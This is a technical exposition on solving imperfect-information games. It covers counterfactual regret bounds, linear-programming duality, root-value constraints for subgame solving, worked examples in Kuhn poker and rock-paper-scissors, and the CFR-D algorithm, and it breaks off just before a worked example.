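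Kroer's *Lecture Note 6* (2022) gives a tighter bound by keeping the reach probabilities. The gain is at most the maximum of Σ_I π′_i(I) · g_i(I) over all strategies of player i. This helps when a player can't visit every information set with a positive local gain. Suppose player one first opens one of two doors, and behind each is a decision with a local gain of 1. The plain sum is 2, but player one can open only one door, so Kroer's bound is 1. In MacQueen's game the tighter bound is still 4, because player two chooses between the later information sets, and π′_1 = 1 at both if player one continues.

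In rock-paper-scissors, each player makes only one decision, so the bound is exact. If player one mixes evenly and player two always plays rock, player one's local gain is 1, from switching to paper, and player two's is 0.

Player two is playing badly here, but player one has the positive local gain because a weakness in one player's strategy is an opportunity for the other. In a zero-sum game, the players' largest possible gains add up to the sum of their strategies' exploitabilities. When player one plays the even mixture against "always rock", player one could gain 1 and player two could gain 0, while the even mixture has exploitability 0 and "always rock" has exploitability 1. When player one plays "always paper" against "always rock", player one could gain 0 and player two could gain 2, but each strategy has exploitability 1. The local gains of both players together therefore put a limit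 on the total exploitability, but they don't always show how to divide it between the two strategies.

CFR uses the version of this theorem for repeated play. At each information set, it records each action's regret, which is how much more the action would have earned, on average over the rounds so far, than the strategies the player used. These regrets can all be negative, so the theorem adds up only the positive ones. CFR keeps the regrets small at each information set separately, and the bound on the total shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. If both players' average regrets for the whole game are below ε, neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average strategies.

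The theorem guarantees that CFR converges, but its bound can be far above the true error. People usually measure the error of a finished strategy by computing a best response to it. Zinkevich and colleagues did this for a simplified version of limit Texas hold'em. After two billion rounds of CFR, a best-responding opponent within the simplified game could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand.

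### An upper and a lower bound on the value of the game

Linear programming gives another way to see the same certificate. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel (1996) and von Stengel (1996) showed how to use linear programs to find equilibria of two-player zero-sum games in sequence form. In this form, each player's strategy is a realization plan. A player with 30 two-way decisions has a realization plan of only 61 numbers, one for each action and one for the empty sequence.

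Finding a best response to a fixed opponent is a linear program, because a player's expected utility is linear in the player's own plan. Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose solutions put bounds on the first. In this case, the dual has one variable w(I) for each of player i's information sets, and one constraint for each action:

w(I) ≥ r_i(I,a) + Σ_{I′} w(I′)

The dual minimizes the total value at the start of the game, which is the sum of w over player i's first information sets, plus any payoffs from leaves reached before i acts. Its constraints have the same form as the recursion for v*_i. Working backwards from the last decisions, we find that w(I) is at least v*_i(I) under these constraints, and that setting every w(I) equal to v*_i(I) satisfies them all. The best-response counterfactual values therefore solve the dual.

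They may not be the only solution. If an action is worse than the best alternative, w can be higher at the information sets that follow it, by up to the slack described in the previous section, without affecting the total at the start.

A general rule of linear programming called complementary slackness links the two programs. In an optimal solution, a variable can be positive only if the matching constraint holds with equality. Here, a player can give positive probability to a sequence ending in action a at I only if

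w(I) = r_i(I,a) + Σ_{I′} w(I′)

The player uses only actions that achieve the highest value. But the probability of a sequence includes the player's earlier choices, so this rule doesn't restrict what the player does at decisions that their own strategy avoids. An equilibrium computed by a linear program can therefore fail the local test at those decisions until the strategy there is repaired.

Suppose player two's strategy is no longer fixed, and player two chooses a plan to minimize player one's best-response value. The payoffs r_1 are linear in player two's plan, so this is still a linear program. Its dual is player one's problem of choosing a plan to maximize guaranteed winnings. Any strategy for player two gives an upper bound on the value of the game for player one, and any strategy for player one gives a lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, both strategies are optimal.

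Suppose player two folds to a fraction f of bets in Burch's poker hand. With the jack, player one can get −1/2 by checking or (3f − 2)/2 by betting. The king is worth (2 − f)/2. Adding this to the better of the two jack values, player one can win at most the larger of (1 − f)/2 and f.

Now suppose player one bluffs with a fraction b of the jacks. If player two always folds, player one wins b on average, and if player two always calls, player one wins (1 − b)/2. Player one therefore wins at least the smaller of these two amounts on average, whatever player two does.

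| Fraction of bets folded, or of jacks bluffed | Most player one can win if player two folds this often | Least player one can win by bluffing this often |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bounds meet when both fractions are 1/3, which proves that the value of the game is 1/3. When both fractions are 1/2, the bounds are 1/2 and 1/4, a gap of 1/4. This gap equals the sum of the local gains, which are 1/8 for player one with the jack and 1/8 for player two facing a bet.

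### Checking only the trunk

The backward proof can start at the subgame roots instead of the leaves. Suppose the players' strategies inside every subgame are counterfactual best responses to each other. Then all local gains there are zero, and the value v_i(I) at each root information set is the highest player i could get. Only the trunk remains to be checked, and its action values depend only on the root values and the trunk leaves. We can therefore finish the check from the root values without seeing the subgame strategies.

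In the Coin Toss game, suppose player one plays on half the time, whichever way the coin landed. In the subgame, player two then expects the same payoff from guessing heads or tails, so guessing heads a quarter of the time is a best response. This strategy makes playing on worth as much to player one as selling for either side of the coin, so player one has no local gain in the trunk, and the profile is an equilibrium.

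The test needs counterfactual best responses in the subgame, because with ordinary ones it can miss a profitable deviation. Suppose the first decision in In or Out is the trunk and the second is the subgame. If the player chooses Out in the trunk, any plan for the subgame is an ordinary best response, including choosing Out again. With that plan, the root value is 0, the same as the payoff for choosing Out at once, so the trunk passes the test even though the player could earn 1. With a counterfactual best response in the subgame, the root value is 1 and the trunk correctly fails.

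*Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) makes a similar distinction between functions that take a trunk strategy and return values for the positions where the trunk ends. Some of these functions give correct values only where the players' own strategies lead, while others also give correct values where a player could have gone by playing differently. The paper shows that we can turn the first kind into the second by correcting the values at information sets that a player would reach only by changing their own strategy.

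Burch and colleagues used this separation to design CFR-D, an algorithm that solves a game without storing a complete strategy. In each round, it solves the subgames one at a time for the current trunk strategy, uses the root values to update the trunk, and throws the subgame strategies away. They estimated that CFR-D could solve two-player limit Texas hold'em in less than 16 gigabytes of memory, while a complete strategy would take more than 200 terabytes to store. But it needs much more computing time, and players must recompute the subgame strategies when they need them.

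The subgame solutions can be approximate. If player i's value at each root information set is within ε of the best possible, then in the whole game i can gain at most the sum of the local gains in the trunk plus ε for each of i's root information sets.

### Beliefs and sequential equilibrium

Economists have a related way of checking decisions one at a time. Kreps and Wilson (1982) introduced sequential equilibrium, which requires players to have reasonable plans even for situations they don't expect to arise. At each information set, the player assigns probabilities, called beliefs, to the states in the set, and the player's strategy from there on must be the best one given those beliefs. The beliefs must also be consistent, which means they are the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives for strategies that play every action with positive probability, as those strategies approach the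 actual ones.

When π_-i(I) is positive, consistency requires player i to believe that state h has probability π_-i(h)/π_-i(I). The divided form of counterfactual value is therefore player i's expected payoff under these beliefs. In Burch's hand, if player two faces a bet, they should assign probability (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 to player one holding the jack.

Dividing doesn't change which action is best, so the local test and sequential equilibrium require the same thing at these information sets, including those that player i avoids, such as the second decision in In or Out. In this respect the local test is stricter than Nash equilibrium.

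The backward proof is also closely related to the one-shot deviation principle. Under this principle, a player who can't gain by changing any single decision, given how they will play afterwards, can't gain by changing several. Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1996) showed that the principle holds in games with hidden information if beliefs satisfy a weak form of consistency.

Without such a condition, it can fail. Suppose a player may quit for 0 or go on to guess how a coin landed, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. The player is sure of heads when deciding whether to quit but would be sure of tails when guessing, although no new information arrives in between. Guessing tails is best under the later belief, and given that plan, quitting is best under the earlier one. But under the earlier belief, going on and guessing heads would win 1. Counterfactual values rule out such reversals because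 the weights at every information set come from the same strategies and chance probabilities.

The two approaches differ when π_-i(I) is zero, meaning the opponent and chance never lead play to I. All the weights in the counterfactual value are then zero, so every action has counterfactual value 0 and any plan passes the local test. Sequential equilibrium still requires the player to have some belief at I and to choose the best action under it.

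Kroer's simplified model of the Cuban missile crisis shows the difference. The game isn't zero-sum, but the proof of the local test doesn't require it to be. The United States can do nothing or respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba. If it does nothing, the payoffs are 0 for the United States and 2 for the Soviet Union. If it responds, the Soviet Union chooses between nuclear war, with a payoff of −1,000 for each side, and a compromise, with payoffs of 2 for the United States and 1 for the Soviet Union.

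Suppose the Soviet Union plans to choose war and the United States does nothing. The United States passes the local test because responding would be worth −1,000. The Soviet Union also passes because the United States never responds, which makes the counterfactual values of war and compromise both 0. The profile is a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on a threat that the Soviet Union would not want to carry out. Sequential equilibrium excludes it because, if the United States did respond, the Soviet Union would compromise and get 1 rather than −1,000, so the United States should respond.

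Morrill and colleagues define a condition called observable sequential rationality, which uses counterfactual values and deliberately accepts any behaviour at information sets that the other players' strategies never lead to. They argue that this makes no difference when judging past play, because the player never experienced those situations. Burch notes that in a two-player zero-sum game, a player whose equilibrium strategy is poor at such an information set is still guaranteed at least the value of the game, even if the opponent does go there. But the player may miss a chance to win more after an opponent's mistake.

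## When do a player's equilibrium values fix the opponent's strategy?

A player's root values depend on how the opponent plays inside the subgame. If we know the player's equilibrium values, we can look for the opponent strategies that don't let any of those values rise. In some games only one strategy qualifies.

### From values to limits

Take an equilibrium, and let v̄_i(I) be the highest counterfactual value that player i can get at root information set I against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. Now let the opponent change strategy inside the subgame and nowhere else. As before, v*_i(I) is the highest value player i can get at I, this time against the new strategy. The new strategy is acceptable if

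v*_i(I) ≤ v̄_i(I) for every root information set I of player i.

An acceptable strategy is as safe as the one it replaces. With any given trunk strategy, player i earns at most T_i + Σ_I π_i(I) · v*_i(I). The opponent's trunk strategy hasn't changed, so T_i hasn't either, and reach probabilities are never negative. Player i therefore can't earn more than they could against the equilibrium strategy, and the opponent is still guaranteed the value of the game. Burch describes the root values as a summary of the best a player could do with any trunk strategy. These values are called constraint values when they are used as upper limits.

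The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If player i has a better option elsewhere, as in some versions of Coin Toss, a root value can rise a little above its limit without giving player i a reason to switch.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose player two chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Player one's root values are s − p for rock, r − s for paper and p − r for scissors, and at equilibrium all three are 0. An acceptable strategy for player two must therefore satisfy

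s − p ≤ 0, r − s ≤ 0, p − r ≤ 0.

These inequalities rearrange to s ≤ p, p ≤ r and r ≤ s. Together they give s ≤ p ≤ r ≤ s, so the three probabilities are equal. Since they add up to 1, each is 1/3, so only the even mixture is acceptable.

We need all three inequalities for this. Without the one for scissors, "always paper" would satisfy the other two, even though player one could win every round with scissors.

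A program that has only approximately solved the game will have slightly wrong limits. Suppose each limit is a small ε instead of 0. The acceptable strategies then form a small triangle around the even mixture. One corner is r = 1/3 + ε, p = 1/3 − ε, s = 1/3, and rotating the three moves gives the other two. No probability differs from 1/3 by more than ε, so in this game a small error in the values can change the strategy only slightly.

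### Three-card poker

Kuhn poker is a better test because the subgame has some structure. Each player puts 1 chip in the pot before receiving a card. Player one then checks or bets 1 more chip. If player one bets, player two can fold and lose 1 chip, or call. After a call, the higher card wins 2 chips. If player one checks, player two can check or bet. After a second check, the higher card wins 1 chip. After a bet, player one must fold or call.

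Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, found every optimal strategy for this game in 1950. Player one has a whole family of them, one for each α from 0 to 1/3:

- with the jack, bet with probability α, and fold if player two bets after a check;
- with the queen, always check, and call a bet with probability c = α + 1/3;
- with the king, bet with probability 3α, and call any bet after a check.

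Player two has only one optimal strategy. They bluff with a third of their jacks after a check, call a bet with a third of their queens, and always bet or call with the king. Otherwise they check or fold.

With player one's opening decision in the trunk, one subgame begins after player one checks. Player one's strategy there is the probability of calling a bet with each card. We want to know whether player two's equilibrium values are enough to recover c.

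Suppose player two holds the jack. Player one has the queen with weight 1/6, or the king with weight (1 − 3α)/6, since player one has already bet the other kings. If player two checks, they lose 1 chip in both cases, so checking is worth −(2 − 3α)/6. If player two bluffs, the queen folds with probability 1 − c and calls with probability c, which gives player two an average of (1 − c) − 2c = 1 − 3c. The king always calls, and player two loses 2. Bluffing is therefore worth

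(1/6) · [1 − 3c − 2(1 − 3α)].

At c = α + 1/3 this comes to −(2 − 3α)/6, the same as checking, so that is player two's equilibrium value with the jack. Keeping the value of a bluff at or below this level requires

1 − 3c − 2 + 6α ≤ −2 + 3α, or c ≥ α + 1/3.

If player one called less often, player two would profit by bluffing with every jack.

Now suppose player two holds the king. Player one has the jack with weight (1 − α)/6 or the queen with weight 1/6. A bet wins 1 from the jack, which folds, and an average of 1 + c from the queen, so it is worth

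(1/6) · [(1 − α) + 1 + c] = (2 − α + c)/6.

Betting a king after a check has counterfactual value (2 − α + c)/6, where c is the probability that the opponent calls with a queen. At equilibrium this is 7/18, which is more than the (2 − α)/6 from checking. The value stays at or below 7/18 only if c ≤ α + 1/3.

The two inequalities leave only c = α + 1/3. If α is 1/6, for example, player one must call with exactly half of the queens. Calling with 40% of them raises player two's value with the jack from −0.25 to −0.20, and calling with 60% raises player two's value with the king from about 0.389 to 0.406.

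So far we have assumed that player one folds the jack and calls with the king. The same two inequalities imply this too, if α is below 1/3. Let c_J and c_K be player one's probabilities of calling with the jack and the king. The limits become

jack: c + (1 − 3α) · c_K ≥ 4/3 − 2α

king: c + (1 − α) · c_J ≤ 1/3 + α

Subtracting the jack's inequality from the king's gives

(1 − α) · c_J + (1 − 3α) · (1 − c_K) ≤ 0.

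Neither term on the left can be negative, so both must be zero. So c_J = 0 and, if α is less than 1/3, c_K = 1. This strategy also keeps player two within the limit for the queen, which is α/3, the value of checking. Betting the queen would be worth (5α − 1)/6, which is at most α/3 for any α up to 1/3.

At α = 1/3 the factor 1 − 3α is zero, so c_K drops out. Player one then bets every king and never has one after checking, so player two's values can't depend on how player one would play a king there. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trains poker programs to exploit weak play, uses this member of the family as its reference strategy. Its table still has player one calling with a king after checking, which is sensible, but the root values don't require it.

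We can check the whole solution with the local test. After a check, player two does equally well by bluffing or checking with the jack. After a bet, player two does equally well by calling or folding with the queen. Against player two's strategy, player one's jack is worth −1/3 whether they bet or check, and the king is worth 7/18 either way. With the queen, checking is worth −1/9 whether player one then folds or calls, and betting is worth only −1/6. Player one's values add up to −1/3 − 1/9 + 7/18 = −1/18, the game value Kuhn found. *The Curvature Shadow* (2026), a paper on how algorithms choose among several equilibria, reports a numerical check of the family at 40 points. The players' combined gain from deviating was at most about 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero up to rounding error.

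### One value for the game, many for its parts

The value of a zero-sum game is the same at every equilibrium, but the root values need not be. Player two's values in Kuhn poker are:

| Player two's card | Value after a check | Value after a bet | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/3 + α/2 | −α/2 | −1/3 |
| Queen | α/3 | −2α/3 | −α/3 |
| King | 7/18 | α/3 | 7/18 + α/3 |
| All cards | 1/18 + 5α/6 | −5α/6 | 1/18 |

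The bottom right entry doesn't contain α, but most of the others do. Player two's value with the queen facing a bet, for instance, is −2α/3, which is 0 if player one never bets and −2/9 if α is 1/3. A higher α lowers the value of player two's queens and raises the value of their kings by the same amount.

Some of this variation comes from the weights. If we divide the queen's value by the probability that player two faces a bet with it, we get −1 for every positive α, because folding loses exactly 1 chip. But other values vary under both conventions. After a check, the queen's divided value is α/(1 − 2α), which rises from 0 to 1 as α goes from 0 to 1/3. At α = 1/3, player one bets every king, so if player two holds the queen and player one checks, player two knows that player one has the jack.

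Schmid makes the same point with the rock-paper-scissors subgame. Player two has many optimal responses to the even mixture, and each gives player one a different list of root values. In Kuhn poker, the values vary even among equilibria of the whole game.

A player's best-response values depend only on the opponent's strategy, so they can vary between equilibria only if the opponent has more than one equilibrium strategy. In Kuhn poker, player two has only one equilibrium strategy, so player one's best-response values are the same in every equilibrium.

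This asymmetry depends on the size of the bet. Kuhn also solved the game for other bets. If the bet is smaller than the ante, each player has a unique optimal strategy, so the values are unique too. If the bet is twice the ante, player one has a unique strategy, but player two can bluff with any fraction x of their jacks up to 1/2, so player one's values vary. For example, with an ante of 1, player one's queen is worth −x/3 after a check. Kuhn remarks that games with unique optimal strategies are dense among all games, so an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can turn any game into one of them. But exact ties like those in Kuhn poker are common in games that people make up, because the payoffs are usually small whole numbers.

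The equilibrium strategies in player one's family also perform differently against weak opponents. In *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) had a program play one of these strategies while it learned the habits of a player two with a fixed, flawed strategy, and then switch to exploiting those habits. The program learned faster if it bet often with the king, and strategies that bet the king more than 70% of the time had an advantage against every opponent tested.

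Because the values can vary, the limits must come from an equilibrium that uses the trunk strategy we are keeping. Suppose player one's trunk strategy has α = 0.1, which requires c to be about 0.43, but we take player two's limits from the equilibrium with α = 0.3. The limit for the jack is then too high. Even if player one folds every jack and calls with every king, the inequalities allow any c from about 0.23 to 0.43. At the lower end, player two can gain about 0.07 chips per hand by always bluffing with the jack. If we instead keep a trunk with α = 0.3 and take the limits from the equilibrium with α = 0.1, no strategy satisfies the inequalities. Player two earns more than the limit with the jack just by checking, and player one can't prevent that inside the subgame.

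### The shape of the acceptable set

In general, the acceptable strategies form a polytope, which is a bounded region with flat sides, like a polygon or a cube. A line segment and a single point also count. Koller and colleagues proved, and *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019) explains, that the set of all the opponent's realization plans is a polytope, because linear equations and the rule against negative probabilities define it. The acceptable strategies are the part of this polytope that satisfies the limits on the root values.

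If player i has no decisions left after the root, each root value is linear in the opponent's plan, so each limit on a root value puts one linear constraint on that plan. If player i still has decisions to make, the value of every plan they could follow from the root must stay within the limit, so one limit can impose several linear constraints.

In Kuhn poker, player one's equilibrium values fix player two's strategy after a check. Let e_J, e_Q and e_K be player two's probabilities of betting after a check with each card. Player one's limit with the queen is −1/9. If player one plans to fold to a bet, the queen is worth −e_J/3, so the limit requires e_J ≥ 1/3. If player one plans to call, the queen is worth (e_J − e_K)/6, so the limit requires e_K ≥ e_J + 2/3. Since e_K can't be more than 1, player two must bluff with exactly a third of the jacks and bet every king. Player one's limit with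 the king is 7/18, which requires e_J + e_Q ≤ 1/3, so player two never bets the queen.

After a bet, player one has no more decisions. Player two calls with probability d_J when holding a jack, d_Q with a queen and d_K with a king. The limit for player one's jack gives d_Q + d_K ≥ 4/3, and the limit for the king gives d_J + d_Q ≤ 1/3. Together they require d_K − d_J ≥ 1, so player two must call with every king and fold every jack. The two limits then require player two to call with exactly a third of the queens. Player one's root values therefore fix player two's whole strategy.

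In a larger game, listing every plan would take too long. We can instead add the limits to the linear program for finding equilibria, which *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) writes in terms of one player's realization plan and the other player's dual variables. If we require the dual variables w(I) to be no higher than the limits at the root, we need only one inequality for each of player i's actions. The acceptable realization plans are those that satisfy all of these inequalities.

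An acceptable strategy is the only one if every change to it either raises a root value that is already at its limit or breaks the rules for probabilities. We only need to check small changes, because if two strategies are acceptable, so is every mixture of them, and some mixtures are as close as we like to the first. In Kuhn poker, lowering c raises player two's value with the jack, raising c raises their value with the king, and both values are already at their limits.

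For a strategy with d free numbers, at least d + 1 inequalities must hold with equality at the same point to rule out every other strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has two free numbers, because the third probability follows from the other two, and it needs all three inequalities. Player one's strategy after a check in Kuhn poker has three free numbers, and four inequalities determine it: the limit for player two's jack, the limit for player two's king, c_J ≥ 0, and c_K ≤ 1.

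What counts as a single strategy depends on how we describe strategies. Kuhn first described player one's solutions as mixtures of complete plans, and the optimal mixtures form a five-dimensional set. If we instead describe them by the probabilities at each decision, they reduce to the one-parameter family above, because many mixtures lead to the same play. Realization plans also leave out choices at decisions that the opponent's own strategy never reaches, such as calling with the king at α = 1/3. The acceptable set is then a single realization plan, even though the probability of that call is free.

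When the opponent has a safe option, a player's equilibrium values can allow more than one opponent strategy. Suppose player one hides a coin showing heads or tails, and player two guesses or declares a draw. Player one gains 1 from a wrong guess, loses 1 from a right guess, and gets 0 from a draw. If player two guesses heads with probability h and tails with probability t, player one's root values are t − h for heads and h − t for tails. Neither value can exceed its equilibrium limit of 0, so h must equal t. Player two can therefore declare a draw as often as they like, provided they split their remaining guesses evenly. These strategies form a line segment, and they all give player one the same values. *The Curvature Shadow* uses a family of equilibria with this form as one of its test cases.

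The set can be even larger if the limits are loose. Kubíček and colleagues use a version of matching pennies in which player two secretly chooses heads or tails, and player one then chooses heads, tails or forfeit. Player one wins 1 by matching, gets 0 by not matching and loses 1 by forfeiting. Let h, t and f be the probabilities that player one chooses heads, tails and forfeit. Player two's root values are f − h for heads and f − t for tails.

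At the equilibrium, player one chooses heads and tails each half the time, and both of player two's values are −1/2. With these as limits, h and t must each be at least f + 1/2, which is possible only if f = 0 and h = t = 1/2.

Kubíček and colleagues, however, start from a poor strategy for player one that forfeits half the time and otherwise chooses heads. Player two's values against it are 0 for heads and 1/2 for tails. The limit for heads now requires f ≤ h. The limit for tails, f − t ≤ 1/2, then always holds, because f can't be more than 1/2 if h is at least as large. Player one can therefore use any strategy that forfeits no more often than it chooses heads. These strategies make up half of the triangle of all possible strategies and include the equilibrium strategy, "always heads", "always tails" and the poor strategy.

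Limits this loose can also come from an equilibrium. Suppose player two can quit at the beginning and receive 1. Player two can't do better by playing on, so quitting is a best response to anything player one does. Since player two never enters the subgame, player one doesn't need to play well there, and the poor strategy is part of an equilibrium. Its values of 0 and 1/2 are therefore equilibrium values, but they still allow half of all strategies.

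### When a bad strategy's values allow nothing else

We can compute limits from any strategy, even one that isn't part of an equilibrium. Programs usually compute them from a blueprint, an existing and usually approximate strategy for the whole game. An acceptable replacement is then at least as hard to exploit as the blueprint. But the blueprint may be the only acceptable strategy, even if it is a bad one.

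Kubíček and colleagues show this with the blueprint "always rock". In our version of the game, where player one moves first, this strategy gives player one root values of 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors. With those as limits, player two needs

s − p ≤ 0, r − s ≤ 1, p − r ≤ −1.

The limit for scissors requires r ≥ 1 + p. Since r can't be more than 1, r = 1 and p = 0, which leaves s = 0. Only "always rock" is acceptable, although player one can beat it every round with paper.

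The even mixture would be much better for player two, since it lowers player one's best payoff from 1 to 0. But it violates the inequalities because it raises the value of scissors from −1 to 0. That increase wouldn't hurt player two, since player one would get 0 from every move, less than they can get now by playing paper. The inequalities limit each root value separately, so a large improvement against paper can't make up for a concession to scissors. Kubíček and colleagues conclude that the two standard methods of enforcing these limits can't recover the even mixture from this blueprint.

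The same is true of every other blueprint in rock-paper-scissors. Player one's three root values always add up to 0, so a new strategy for player two that raises none of them must leave all three unchanged. The values also determine the strategy. For example, player two's probability of rock, r, is a third of 1 + (r − s) − (p − r), where r − s and p − r are player one's values for paper and scissors. Any change to player two's strategy therefore raises at least one of the values, whether the blueprint is the even mixture or "always rock".

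In Kuhn poker, whether the blueprint's values fix player one's strategy depends on the kind of mistake the blueprint makes. Suppose player one's trunk strategy has α = 1/6, so that they should call with half of their queens after checking, but the blueprint never calls with the queen. Player two can then bluff with every jack. The blueprint's limit for the jack rules out calling less, and its limit for the king rules out calling more. The blueprint is therefore the only acceptable strategy, by the same argument that fixed player one's strategy at equilibrium. Player two gains 1/6 of a chip per hand compared with equilibrium by best responding to it.

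A blueprint that always calls with the queen can be improved. Player two's best response is to check every jack instead of bluffing, which is worth −1/4, the same as at equilibrium. The limit for the jack then requires the calling frequency c to be at least 1/2, while the limit for the king allows any c up to 1. Player one can therefore reduce c to the correct frequency, 1/2, without raising either value. Calling with more than half of the queens raised the value of player two's kings but did not lower the value of the jack, since player two could always check it.

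## Why do equilibrium values not reveal a player's own strategy?

A player's equilibrium values at the root of a subgame restrict the opponent's strategy, but they can leave the player's own strategy in the trunk almost completely undetermined. This is a problem for programs that search ahead. A chess program can look a few moves ahead, estimate the value of each position it reaches, and choose the move that leads to the best one. The same method fails in a game as small as rock-paper-scissors.

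### Three options worth nothing

Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. Player one again moves first and hides the move. At equilibrium, both players choose rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20% of the time:

| Player one's hidden move | Payoff against rock | Payoff against paper | Payoff against scissors | Root value at equilibrium |
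|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 | −0.4 + 0.4 = 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 | −0.8 + 0.8 = 0 |

Suppose a program playing as player one looks one move ahead and uses these root values in place of the rest of the game. Its three options are all worth 0, so every mixture of them is too. Always playing scissors therefore looks as good as the equilibrium mixture, although player two can answer it with rock and win 2 every time.

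The three zeros do determine player two's strategy. As the previous section showed, player two can keep all three values at or below 0 only by choosing rock and paper each twice as often as scissors. Player one is indifferent between the moves because of how player two mixes, so the indifference is information about player two.

To find player one's mixture in the same way, we need to know what each reply is worth to player two. Let x_R, x_P and x_S be player one's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. Player two's replies are then worth 2x_S − x_P for rock, x_R − 2x_S for paper and 2x_P − 2x_R for scissors. To guarantee the value of the game, player one must keep all three at or below 0, and only the 40/40/20 mixture does this. But the program that looked one move ahead stopped its search before these replies.

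Values are enough to identify the strategy when one action is worth more than all the others, since an equilibrium strategy that reaches the decision must choose that action. When a player has to mix, however, the values don't show how often to choose each action. In Burch's simplified poker hand, betting and checking the jack are both worth −1/2 at equilibrium, and these equal values don't show that player one should bluff with a third of the jacks.

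### Values that depend on the ranges

The zeros are correct only if player two keeps playing the equilibrium mixture. If player one moves away from 40/40/20, player two can do better by changing too, and then player one's root values are different:

| Player one's mixture of rock, paper and scissors | Player two's best reply | Player one's root values for rock, paper and scissors | Player one's expected utility |
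|---|---|---|---|
| 50/25/25 | Rock | 0, 1, −2 | −0.25 |
| 50/40/10 | Paper | −1, 0, 2 | −0.3 |
| 30/50/20 | Scissors | 2, −2, 0 | −0.4 |

These values are much more useful. At 50/25/25, for example, they show that player one should choose scissors less often and paper more often.

A program that searches ahead therefore needs a value function that takes both players' ranges and the public information about the subgame as input. The function returns a vector for each player, with one value for every root information set, assuming both players play the subgame optimally given those ranges.

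Kovařík and colleagues allow any function of the trunk strategies that gives a number for each state where the trunk ends, and they call a trunk together with such a function a depth-limited game. Its payoffs depend on where play ends and on the strategies that led there, so it isn't an ordinary game tree. They prove that the values in one subgame depend only on how the players reach the states that share its public history, not on the whole trunk strategy. In general, no smaller group of states is enough to determine those values.

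The output has to be a vector because a single payoff doesn't give an algorithm like CFR enough information. A black box could take a trunk strategy for each player and return the expected payoff if both then play optimally. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, it would correctly return −0.25 for the 50/25/25 mixture, and a player who could try every mixture would eventually find the best one. But CFR compares actions at each information set, and this number doesn't show which move to choose more often.

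Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain the role of the ranges with a card game. Two players each receive one card from a 52-card deck and then choose between folding, calling and raising. In a second version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of every action with every possible card, 156 numbers in all, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the card the player holds. If both players' strategies are common knowledge in the original game, the two versions are strategically the same. But the second version has no private information, and the public actions and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player's card, describe the position completely. The position has a single value, as in chess, but the players now choose their moves from a continuous,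 high-dimensional space.

### Root values as slopes

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues prove that root values are slopes of the value of the subgame. To see why, let W(π_1, π_2) be the subgame's value to player one when the players enter it with ranges π_1 and π_2. Once player two has chosen a strategy for the subgame, the most player one can get is the sum of π_1(I) · v*_1(I) over the root information sets I, where v*_1(I) is player one's highest counterfactual value against that strategy. Player two chooses the strategy that makes the sum as small as possible:

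W(π_1, π_2) = min Σ_I π_1(I) · v*_1(I)

For each strategy of player two, the sum is linear in player one's range. The minimum of several linear functions is concave, so its graph is shaped like a dome with flat faces.

Now suppose player one's range changes from π_1 to π′_1. Player two could keep the same subgame strategy, so the new value to player one can't be higher than that strategy allows:

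W(π′_1, π_2) ≤ W(π_1, π_2) + Σ_I [π′_1(I) − π_1(I)] · v*_1(I)

The root values therefore give the slope, called a supergradient, of a flat surface that touches the dome from above. They predict the effect of a small change in the range and never underestimate the result of a large one.

In weighted rock-paper-scissors, the dome has three faces, one for each of player two's replies:

W = min(x_P − 2x_S, 2x_S − x_R, 2x_R − 2x_P)

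At 50/25/25 the root values are 0, 1 and −2, so moving one percentage point from scissors to paper raises W by 0.01 · [1 − (−2)] = 0.03, from −0.25 to −0.22. Moving ten points raises W only to −0.2, rather than the 0.05 calculated from the same root values, because player two switches from rock to paper along the way.

The three faces meet at 40/40/20, where W reaches its maximum of 0. The equilibrium values of 0, 0 and 0 are the slope of a horizontal surface resting on this peak. If we know a mixture where a horizontal surface rests on the dome, we know that mixture is optimal. If we know only the slope, we can't tell which mixture the peak is at.

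The peak's location depends on how the values change with the range, not on their level. Suppose a program overestimates the value of scissors by 0.1 at every mixture. This adds 0.1 · x_S to the height of the dome, but the three faces still meet at 40/40/20, and the peak is sharp enough to stay there. It stays there for any constant error smaller than 2 in either direction, but an error that varies from one mixture to another can move it.

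At the peak, all of player two's replies are equally good, so a correct value function could return 0, 1 and −2 instead of three zeros. This is the non-uniqueness described in the previous section. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues note that it is harmless if a program averages the vectors, because any average of supergradients at a point is also a supergradient there.

### CFR-D step by step

The most direct way to get values that respond to the ranges is to solve the subgames again whenever the ranges change. CFR-D, the algorithm that Burch and colleagues designed to avoid storing a complete strategy, does this. Burch sets out the steps of each round in detail:

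1. The program computes a current trunk strategy for both players from the regrets so far. It gives each action a probability proportional to its regret, ignoring negative regrets, or mixes evenly if no regret is positive. It adds this strategy to a running average.
2. It turns each subgame into a complete game by starting it with a chance event, whose probabilities are those of arriving at each root state under the current trunk strategy. It solves this game and corrects the solution where necessary, so that both strategies are counterfactual best responses.
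3. It computes both players' root values, adds them to another running average, and deletes the subgame strategy.
4. It works backwards from the root values to find the value of every action in the trunk, and updates the regrets.

At the end, the program returns the average trunk strategy and the average root values. The strategy from the last round may be far from equilibrium.

Here are the first three rounds for weighted rock-paper-scissors. Player one's trunk has one decision, and solving the subgame just means finding player two's best reply:

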